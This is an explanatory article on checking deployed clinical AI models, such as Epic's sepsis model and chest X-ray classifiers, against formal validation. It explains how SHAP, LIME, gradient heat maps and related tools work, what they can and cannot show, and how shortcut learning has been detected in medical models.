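# Checking a deployed clinical AI model with explanation tools: preliminary findings and formal validation

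## What makes a clinical AI model reliable, and what counts as evidence?

A clinical AI model is software that has learned from data to produce a diagnosis, a risk score, an image finding or text for use in patient care. A common kind estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and alerts staff when the risk score crosses a threshold. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, makes one of the most widely used sepsis models. By Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

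A hospital deciding whether to keep using such a model can use explanation tools, which identify the inputs, concepts or training examples that influenced an output. It can also use formal validation, which consists of planned studies that compare the model's outputs, or the effects of using it, with patient outcomes. An explanation tool can give results within hours, while a validation study on new patients usually takes months.

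### A sepsis alert that draws complaints

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from its Epic sepsis model because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between the third week before the first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The nurses were right about the volume, but the study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a model that was working correctly might also have raised more alerts.

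An analyst at a hospital in this position who wants an answer the same day would usually choose SHAP, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one patient's score. It calculates this number by averaging the input's effect over all orders in which the inputs could be added. SHAP is quick to compute for models built from decision trees, such as the second Epic version. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) timed the standard SHAP package on a model of 100 trees. It took 151 seconds for 472,432 rows of fraud data with 397 inputs, and 51 minutes for about three million rows of network data. A more accurate variant would have taken the same package an estimated ten days on the fraud data, while Nadel and Wettenstein's own algorithm took 12 seconds. The analyst needs access to the trees, which the vendor of a proprietary model may not give. With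 that access, the plots can be ready by the afternoon, and they might show that fever and fast breathing account for most of the new alerts.

Whether that answers the nurses depends on what the hospital means by a reliable model.

### Five claims behind one word

"Reliable" can stand for at least five claims about a model:

- It ranks patients correctly, with higher scores for those who have or will develop the condition.
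- Its risks are calibrated, so that about 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition.
- It works for each patient group, for instance by age, sex or ethnicity.
- It keeps working at this site over time, despite drift, meaning changes in patients, equipment or practice.
- Its use improves care.

Ranking and calibration have standard measures. An invented ward of 100 patients, 10 of whom develop sepsis, is enough to show how they work.

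| Predicted risk | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| 20% | 30 | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| 4% | 50 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. If the alert fires only for patients with a predicted risk of 60%, it flags 6 of the 10 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 60%, and does not flag 76 of the 90 without it, a specificity of 84%. Both depend on the threshold. If the alert also fires at a predicted risk of 20%, sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity drops to 54%. Nurses mostly notice the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are right. It is 6 in 20 at the higher threshold and 9 in 50 at the lower one.

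The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. The ward contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The model orders 710 of them correctly, counting each tie as half, so its AUC is 0.79. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking an AUC of 1. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) points out that what counts as a good value between these depends on the context.

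The model is poorly calibrated on this ward. Every predicted risk is twice the observed rate, so the model predicts 20 cases where 10 occur. Halving all the predictions would fix this and leave the AUC at 0.79, because the order of the patients would not change. A SHAP plot would not reveal the problem, because its values add up to the difference between one patient's score and the average score. For a patient in the top row, with a predicted risk of 60%, the plot would look the same whether 30% or 60% of such patients fell ill.

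Even the claim about ranking should state whether the study counted hospital stays or single predictions. The Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can be counted once or several hundred times. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the model had an AUC of 0.86 by hospital stay and 0.62 by single prediction. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%.

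Reliability in each patient group is checked with the same measures, calculated separately for each group, and the usual obstacle is having too few cases. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model at a Toronto children's hospital that reads kidney ultrasound images and predicts which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. In the last round of testing, its sensitivity among girls was 100%, based on only six obstructed kidneys. They could not report sensitivity for one postal area.

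The same project shows how a model can fail over time. The AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original dataset, but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients seen between August and December 2020. The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. Most of the drop came from the image files, which were processed JPEGs in the original set and PNGs in the new one. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC recovered to about 0.85. Faults like this are one reason Collins and colleagues object to treating any model as conclusively "validated". Performance varies between places and periods, and no study can show that a model will always perform well.

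An accurate model does not necessarily improve care. A correct alert may change nothing if it arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics, and it may go unread among twenty false ones. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital encounters, but its design did not allow any conclusion about deaths or other clinical outcomes. Evidence on whether AI models improve care is rare. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found an evaluation of clinical effectiveness for three of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025.

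### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. The best-known example is a hospital's tag on a chest X-ray. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone would therefore give an AUC of 0.861.

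The pneumonia model could also have used the hospital where an image was taken to make its predictions. A second network, which the team trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. Heat maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. On new images from both hospitals together, the pneumonia model reached an AUC of 0.931. When it was tested on each hospital separately, so that the origin of an image could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at one and 0.733 at the other. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

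These hospitals differ in many ways, so the team also built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. With equal rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model used where an image came from to predict pneumonia. The heat maps alone could not have provided that evidence, and they made the problem look smaller than it was. Most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have fixed the problem.

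Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that has learned to detect the tube may do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, for whom the diagnosis matters most. Such a model could still have a good external AUC, but a heat map centred on the tube would at least raise suspicion.

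### What each kind of evidence is about

The main kinds of validation differ in whose data they use and in whether clinicians see the output:

- Internal validation measures performance on data from the same source as the training data.
- External validation measures it on patients from a place or period that the developers did not use.
- A silent trial runs the model on live patients and hides its output from clinicians.
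- Prospective validation tests a fixed model on new patients under a plan written before anyone knows the results.
- A randomised trial assigns patients or wards by chance to care with or without the model and compares what happens to them.

The categories overlap, and a silent trial is often prospective as well. Hiding the model's output is particularly useful in sepsis studies, which commonly identify the condition from orders for cultures and antibiotics. A visible alert can prompt those orders, making the model look more accurate than it is.

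All five compare the model with events outside it, which an explanation does not do. An explanation is evidence about what the model uses, while validation is evidence about how often the model is right and what follows from its use. A faithful explanation, one that correctly reports what the model used, can accompany a wrong prediction as well as a right one. In *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, Gerdes (2024) adds that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model, so their faithfulness also needs checking. There is disagreement about how much weight explanations deserve beside validation, and Gerdes wants hospitals to have both.

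The first Epic sepsis model shows how the two kinds of evidence complement each other. It used antibiotics as a predictor, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. An attribution plot can reveal this in an afternoon and give the hospital good reason to worry, but measuring how many patients the model misses requires comparing its scores with outcomes. Earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* made that comparison for admitted patients and found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Until someone makes such a comparison, any problem the plot suggests is a preliminary finding, meaning a result from a quick explanation check that nobody has yet tested against patient outcomes.

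### Data, staff and time

| Check | Data | Staff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP on stored records | The model and its inputs; no outcomes | An analyst, and a clinician to judge the plots | Minutes to an hour of computing in the tests by Nadel and Wettenstein |
| Internal or external validation on stored records | Past inputs with known outcomes | Analysts, and clinicians to define the outcome | No wait for new patients |
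| Silent trial | Live inputs, outcomes collected later | Engineers, and researchers separate from the treating team | Five months for the first round by Kwong and colleagues |
| Prospective validation | New patients and their outcomes | A research team and ethics approval at each site | Two to 17 months of data per site in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues |
| Randomised trial | Outcomes with and without the model | Trial staff, and clinicians who use the model | Recruitment and follow-up of both groups |

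Most of the time in a prospective study goes to waiting for patients. In the 2026 sepsis study, the analysis took four weeks. The wait depends on how many cases a site sees. Emory Healthcare, with six hospitals, recorded 1,880 sepsis encounters in two months, while Oregon Health & Science University took more than 17 months to record 2,326. A large system that studies a common condition with a quick outcome can get an answer within a few months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent test of a model that predicts length of stay, covering 1,052 admissions at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital. Randomised trials are more expensive, and *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and careful use of existing data before a hospital commits to one.

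It is easy to underestimate how much staff time validation takes. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, clinical experts at Duke University's health system help define the outcome and set performance targets before anyone builds a model. Evaluators count the alerts per shift and the minutes each one takes to assess. The model then has to pass tests on past patients before it runs silently on live data. Other hospitals do less. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all reported the AUC or similar figures, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patients. This check is the slow, expensive part of the work, and no explanation tool can replace it.

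## How do explanation tools work, and what does their output say?

Explanation tools differ in what they return and in the access they need. Some need only a way to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Others need the model's internal weights or training data, which a vendor may not share.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | The model's outputs, one patient, reference patients | A number for each input |
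| LIME | The model's outputs, one patient, text or image | Weights for a few inputs, words or image regions |
| Gradient saliency | The network's weights, one image | A heat map, pixel by pixel |
| Grad-CAM | The network's weights, one image | A coarse heat map |
| TCAV | The network's internal values, example images of a concept, control images | The share of images in which the concept raises the score |
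| Training-point ranking | The network's weights, the labelled training data, one case | A ranked list of training cases |
| Counterfactual image | The classifier, an image-generating model, one image | An altered image that gets a different output |

### SHAP by hand

SHAP's averaging over orders comes from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used the rule to divide a model's output among its inputs.

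An invented sepsis model with two yes-or-no inputs shows the arithmetic. Let a stand for fever and b for high lactate, a blood value that often rises when tissues are short of oxygen:

risk = 0.05 + 0.10a + 0.20b + 0.10ab

The last term adds extra risk when a patient has both. The reference patient, with whom SHAP compares everyone else, has neither.

| Patient | Risk | Risk with 0.30 added |
|---|---|---|
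| Neither (reference) | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Fever only | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| High lactate only | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.75 |

If a patient has both fever and high lactate, adding fever first raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.15, and adding lactate then raises it to 0.45. Fever has added 0.10 and lactate 0.30. If lactate comes first, each adds 0.20. Across the two orders, fever adds an average of 0.15 and lactate 0.25. These averages and the base value of 0.05, which is the reference patient's risk, add up to the patient's risk of 0.45.

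With more inputs the principle is the same. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and M for the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input i is then the sum, over every set S that leaves i out, of

|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the analyst has fixed what "known" and "unknown" mean, no other additive method has all three of these properties: the values add up to the output, an absent input gets a value of zero, and an input's value never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

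The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of adding 0.30 to every prediction. The differences between the rows stay the same, so the two Shapley values are still 0.15 and 0.25, and only the base value changes, from 0.05 to 0.35. But if the first model was calibrated, every risk is now 30 percentage points too high. For example, 45 of every 100 patients with both findings have sepsis, and the second model predicts 75. To tell which base value is right, an analyst would need to know roughly how many patients with neither finding develop sepsis, which is information about outcomes.

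A real model had a similar problem. Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, trained a tree model on 620,729 visits to three Mayo Clinic emergency departments. Its SHAP plots mostly made clinical sense, with the nurse's urgency rating at the top, and its AUC on 183,789 later visits was 0.870. But it systematically overpredicted admissions when compared with actual outcomes. The calibration intercept was −0.69, so about 33% of patients with a predicted chance of 50% were admitted. The team corrected this by multiplying the log-odds of each prediction by 1.10 and subtracting 0.74. On the log-odds scale, this makes every SHAP value 10% larger and leaves their order unchanged, so plots from before and after would look almost the same.

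The amount of computation SHAP needs depends on the type of model. Calculating exact values normally means going through every combination of inputs, and there are four combinations for two inputs, about a million for 20 and more than a billion for 30. General-purpose versions therefore use a sample of combinations, which makes the values slightly noisy. For tree models, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, developed TreeExplainer, which calculates exact values without going through every combination. They estimated that general-purpose methods would have taken almost two days of processor time on a kidney disease data set with 10,745 visits and 333 inputs.

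### Reference patients and correlated inputs

The choice of reference patient changes the values. If the reference patient in the sepsis example has a fever and normal lactate, the base value is 0.15, fever gets 0 and lactate gets 0.30. Both sets of values are correct, because the original set is relative to someone who has neither finding and the new one is relative to someone who also has a fever.

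An arbitrary reference can produce misleading feature values. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a model that uses height, weight and sex, with a reference of zero for each. A man's sex got a value of 0 when male was coded as 0 and −10 when male was coded as 1, although the two models made identical predictions. Analysts usually avoid this by averaging over many reference patients, which makes the base value the average prediction for that group. A hospital that uses its own inpatients as the reference can still get a different plot from a vendor that uses the training data.

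Correlated inputs cause a harder problem, because SHAP has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown. Suppose another model ignores fever, so that risk = 0.05 + 0.20b. On this ward, fever and high lactate always occur together, and half the patients have both. The average prediction is 0.15 and a patient with both gets 0.25, which leaves 0.10 to divide. There are two common ways to do it:

- Marginal SHAP, also called interventional, fills in an unknown input from randomly chosen reference patients. Learning that the patient has a fever does not change the expected prediction, so fever gets 0 and lactate gets 0.10.
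- Conditional SHAP, also called observational, fills in only values that occur alongside the known ones. Here a fever implies high lactate, so whichever input comes first gets the whole 0.10. On average, each gets 0.05.

Conditional SHAP thus gives half the credit to an input that the model never uses. This kind of error also occurs with real data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from the survey data of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs that the model uses. Marginal SHAP's weakness is that it runs the model on patients who could not exist, such as someone with a very large waist and a very low body mass index. *From Abstract to Actionable*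 warns that unrealistic combinations can produce misleading attributions.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP should depend on the purpose. In a loan model, changing the inputs that marginal SHAP ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those that conditional SHAP ranked highest. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40. For a hospital, marginal SHAP is therefore the better way to find out which inputs a model uses, and conditional SHAP can help reveal that a model is using a stand-in for something it was supposed to ignore, such as ethnicity. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. The 2019 version of TreeExplainer used a conditional method by default and offered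 a marginal one as an option, so two analysts could get different plots from the same model and patient. A SHAP plot is hard to interpret without a record of which method and reference group the analyst used.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps:

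1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of parts removed or greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. Fit a linear model with a limited number of parts to the weighted results.

The output is a short list of parts of the input, each with a positive or negative weight. For a text classifier that sorted forum posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, the list included "Posting", a word from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

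Running the model on the copies takes most of the computing time. On a 2016 laptop, a model of 1,000 trees took under three seconds for 5,000 copies, while a large neural network took about ten minutes for one image. Current hardware is much faster.

LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same patient even when both work as intended. In the sepsis example, suppose LIME gives nearly all the weight to the patient and the two copies with one finding removed. It then assigns 0.20 to fever and 0.30 to lactate, the amounts by which the risk falls when each finding is removed on its own. These add up to 0.50, more than the 0.40 difference in risk between the patient and the reference. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula and the results must add up to that difference. In the example, the Shapley values are the two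 numbers that sum to 0.40 and lie as close as possible to 0.10 and 0.20, the effects of adding each finding alone to the reference. This gives 0.15 for fever and 0.25 for lactate.

LIME's weighting formula is chosen by judgement, and its random copies can produce a slightly different list on each run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cautions against overlooking these sources of uncertainty. The way the case is divided also limits what LIME can detect. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Greying out patches cannot reveal this, because the tone covers the whole picture. The file-format fault in the Toronto kidney model was probably similar, since the difference between a JPEG and a PNG is not confined to one region.

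### Heat maps from gradients

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. Gradient saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for image classifiers, calculates this for every pixel and draws the results as a heat map. It needs only one backward pass through the network, which usually takes well under a second on a graphics processor. The maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. They can also look almost identical for different diagnoses, because they mark pixels that affect the network's outputs in general.

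Gradients can also make an important finding look unimportant. If a large opacity has already pushed the pneumonia score close to its maximum, small changes to the opacity's pixels barely affect the score. Integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a reference image, often a black one, and gradually changing it into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the sepsis formula, fever's gradient rises from 0.10 to 0.20 between the reference patient and the patient with both findings. The average is 0.15, the same as fever's Shapley value, though the two methods do not agree for every model.

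Grad-CAM works on larger regions. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, contains feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image it has detected a certain pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the maps from the last convolutional layer:

1. Calculate the gradient of the diagnosis score for every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map to get one weight per map.
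3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid over the image.

Suppose there are two maps, with weights of 0.8 and −0.3. A cell with values of 1.0 and 2.0 gets 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and appears on the heat map. A cell with values of 0.2 and 1.0 gets 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14, which the method sets to zero. The heat map therefore shows evidence for a diagnosis but not evidence against it. It is also coarse, because the grid had only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. On a chest X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell would be about 140 pixels across. The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image, so it is practical to run on thousands of images in an afternoon.

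Heat maps show which pixels influenced the model's output, but not which property of those pixels mattered. A bright patch over the lung could come from an opacity, a chest tube or the sharpness of the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes between plausible explanations, which match what a clinician would expect, and faithful ones, which reflect what the network computed. A map can highlight the right lesion and still be unfaithful, and a reader can't tell by looking at it.

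### Concepts, training cases and altered images

TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, measures whether a network's output responds to a concept that doctors use. According to the radiology review, the analyst first collects images that show the concept, such as lung nodules with spiky edges, and control images that do not. The network turns each image into a list of internal values, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using those values. The classifier gives a direction in the space of those values that points from the controls towards the concept. TCAV then calculates, for a set of test images, whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for cancer.

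The result is the fraction of images in which the step raises the cancer score, so 0.8 means 80% of them. The fraction does not show how much the score rises, and a tiny increase counts as much as a large one. A direction learned from randomly chosen images also yields some fraction, so analysts need such random directions for comparison. The computing takes minutes, but a radiologist has to find and label the examples, often dozens per concept. TCAV also cannot find a shortcut that nobody thought to test.

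Training-point ranking estimates which training cases most influenced the model's output for a new patient. The ideal calculation would remove one training case, retrain the model and record how that output changes. Repeating this for every case in a training set of 100,000 X-rays would take 100,000 rounds of training. Practical methods instead use gradients to estimate how each training case changed the network's weights and whether the same change would raise or lower the new patient's score. The result is a list of the most influential cases. If the top cases on a pneumonia list all come from one hospital, or have the wrong label, the analyst has a possible problem to investigate.

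This requires computing a gradient for each training case, which can take from minutes to many hours depending on the network. Access to the training images is often the bigger obstacle, because a hospital that buys a model rarely gets them. The ranking is also approximate for deep networks, since training the same network twice on the same data can give slightly different outputs.

A counterfactual image shows how the original image would have to differ for the classifier's output to change. Making one requires a second model trained to generate realistic images of the same type. A program adjusts the generated image until the classifier's output crosses the threshold, while keeping the image as close as possible to the original. The clinician then compares the two images. The result is reassuring if the main difference between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" is an opacity in the lung, but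 not if a hospital's tag has disappeared.

Training the image generator can take days and many thousands of images, though each counterfactual then takes seconds or minutes. The generator may also change several things at once. If enlarged hearts and pacemakers often occurred together in its training images, it may add a pacemaker when it enlarges the heart, and the clinician cannot tell which change affected the output. The analyst can avoid this problem with a simpler method, which is to paint over the tag and run the classifier again. This takes almost no time or computing, but the analyst has to suspect the tag first.

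### Why these tools cannot measure accuracy

None of the methods described so far uses the outcome of the patient whose prediction it explains. This supports a general argument about what they can establish:

1. Each tool calculates its explanation from the model, the patient's inputs and some supporting data, such as reference patients, concept examples or training cases.
2. The outcomes of the patients on whom the hospital now uses the model are not part of this.
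3. Two wards could therefore have the same model and identical patient records but different outcomes, and the tools would give the same explanations on both.
4. Sensitivity, AUC and calibration compare predictions with outcomes, so they would differ between the wards.
5. Explanations that are the same on both wards cannot show on which of them the model is accurate.

If a hospital analyst randomly shuffled the column in the hospital's records that shows who developed sepsis, the model's AUC would fall to about 0.5, but every SHAP value and heat map would stay the same.

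Outcomes enter through the training data, since the model learned from labelled cases and training-point ranking uses those labels directly. But the labels come from earlier patients, often at other hospitals, and the hospital wants to know whether the model works equally well on its current patients.

Clinicians can combine an explanation with their medical knowledge to predict how a model will perform. A radiologist who sees a heat map centred on a metal token knows that tokens do not cause pneumonia, and can reasonably predict that the model will do worse elsewhere. That prediction may well be right, but it does not give the size of the drop. Zech and colleagues needed labelled images from each hospital to measure it.

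In the one exception, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues also used SHAP to explain a model's loss, which is its error on each patient. Calculating that error requires knowing the patient's outcome.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Besides not measuring accuracy, a SHAP value does not necessarily show how much the model's output would change if an input changed, though many people read it that way. In the sepsis example, fever has a Shapley value of 0.15, but removing the fever lowers the patient's predicted risk by 0.20, from 0.45 to 0.25.

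Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the values can be no guide at all to such changes. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- It is complete, which means that the values add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output for the reference patients.
- It is linear, which means that if the model simply adds up separate effects of each input, each input gets the value it would have on its own.

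SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. An invented model whose only input is body temperature illustrates the problem. For this model, completeness alone makes the SHAP value equal to the patient's predicted risk minus the average predicted risk of the reference patients. If a patient at 39°C has a predicted risk of 0.40 and the reference average is 0.25, the SHAP value is 0.15. It would be 0.15 whether the risk was rising or falling steeply at 39°C, as long as the reference average stayed at 0.25. If the average were 0.40, the SHAP value would be zero, even if a small change in temperature would change the risk a great deal.

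The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in one input, such as rising and falling, and any rule that uses the attribution to decide between them. Here sensitivity and specificity measure how often the rule is right about models of each kind, in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A fair coin toss does equally well. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the patient, and adjusts their outputs far from the patient so that both have the same attribution.

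The theorem requires that the input vary continuously, that some reference patients lie outside the small range in question, and that the type of model be flexible enough to take almost any shape outside that range. Common neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models SHAP does show which way the output will move. Tree models predict in steps, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, although the temperature example works just as well with steps.

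The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still do better on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets, none of them patient data. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on the images. SHAP values divide up the output exactly as defined, and the theorem does not show otherwise, but that division is the answer to a different question. The distinction matters in medicine. In one cancer study, for example, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a trial's eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

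The remedy is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and an analyst wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in an input can move the output by more than 1%. According to a formula from Bilodeau and colleagues, five random tries have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect and no chance of a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs change together. Detecting the effect of a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray with a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 runs, or a little over three minutes at 100 images a second.

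### A change in the input is not a change in the patient

Rerunning the model with a changed input shows how the prediction changes, but the patient's actual risk may stay the same. In the sepsis example, paracetamol could bring the temperature down and cut the predicted risk from 0.45 to 0.25 while the infection remained just as dangerous. Chen, Covert and colleagues make the same distinction for marginal SHAP, which corresponds to changing the values entered into the computer, not the things in the world that they represent.

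An input can also get a high value because it reflects what staff already suspect, as antibiotics did in the first Epic sepsis model. Some versions of SHAP take causes into account, but they need a diagram of which inputs affect which others, and Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that nobody has one for most applications. Brown and colleagues add that when inputs are strongly correlated, retraining can shift credit from one to another, which makes a causal reading even less safe.

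### Models that are readable by design

Some models need no separate explanation tool. A points score, a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms can be read directly, as the sepsis formula can. Because the formula is the model, there is no separate explanation to check for faithfulness. There is also no sampling noise, as there is with LIME, and no need to choose reference patients. A shortcut is easier to spot, since a hospital code would appear in the formula with its own coefficient.

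The sepsis formula is equally readable whether it starts with 0.05 or 0.35, and reading it does not show which version is calibrated. Its coefficients describe associations, not causes. When inputs are correlated, a regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, so two equally accurate formulas can appear to support different explanations.

A formula that is too simple can even point to the wrong inputs. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and gradually made the relationship between body mass index and the outcome more curved. A linear model could not fit the curve and began to put weight on irrelevant inputs. Its formula still described the model accurately but became increasingly misleading about what drove the outcome.

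Readable models may also be less accurate. In the emergency department study, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.870 for the best tree model, though Brown and colleagues did little to tune the regression. According to the radiology review, researchers increasingly dispute whether readable models have to be less accurate. If a hospital replaces a model already in use with a readable one, the new model's accuracy on local patients is unknown until someone measures it.

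## What faults have explanation tools found in medical models?

### Asthma as a protective factor

Researchers found one early fault because a model was readable. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one of the project's data sets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method learned readable if-then rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

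The rule reflected a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied asthma patients the care that kept them alive. The project went ahead with logistic regression instead of the network. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight. They knew ways to repair the network for asthma too, but they worried that it might contain similar patterns that nobody could see, for instance about pregnant women, who may also receive unusually aggressive treatment.

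Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An analyst can delete or redraw such a term, though Caruana and colleagues wanted someone to investigate the lung disease and chest pain terms first.

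Comparing predictions with outcomes would not have exposed this fault, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a low predicted risk was correct for them. The error would do harm only once the model influenced who got that care. Recognising it required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

### Covid-19 models and the markers on X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these groups had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the left-right marker, therefore predicted the label perfectly.

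The team reproduced this set-up in Dataset I and built Dataset II as a seemingly safer alternative, with all images from one region of Spain. They trained a standard image network on each and tested each network on both datasets. The AUCs below are from a fuller account of the study in DeGrave (2024), *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*.

| Training data | Covid-negative images | Covid-positive images | AUC on held-out images from the same data set | AUC on the other data set |
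|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from the NIH Clinical Center | 408 from scientific publications and websites | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

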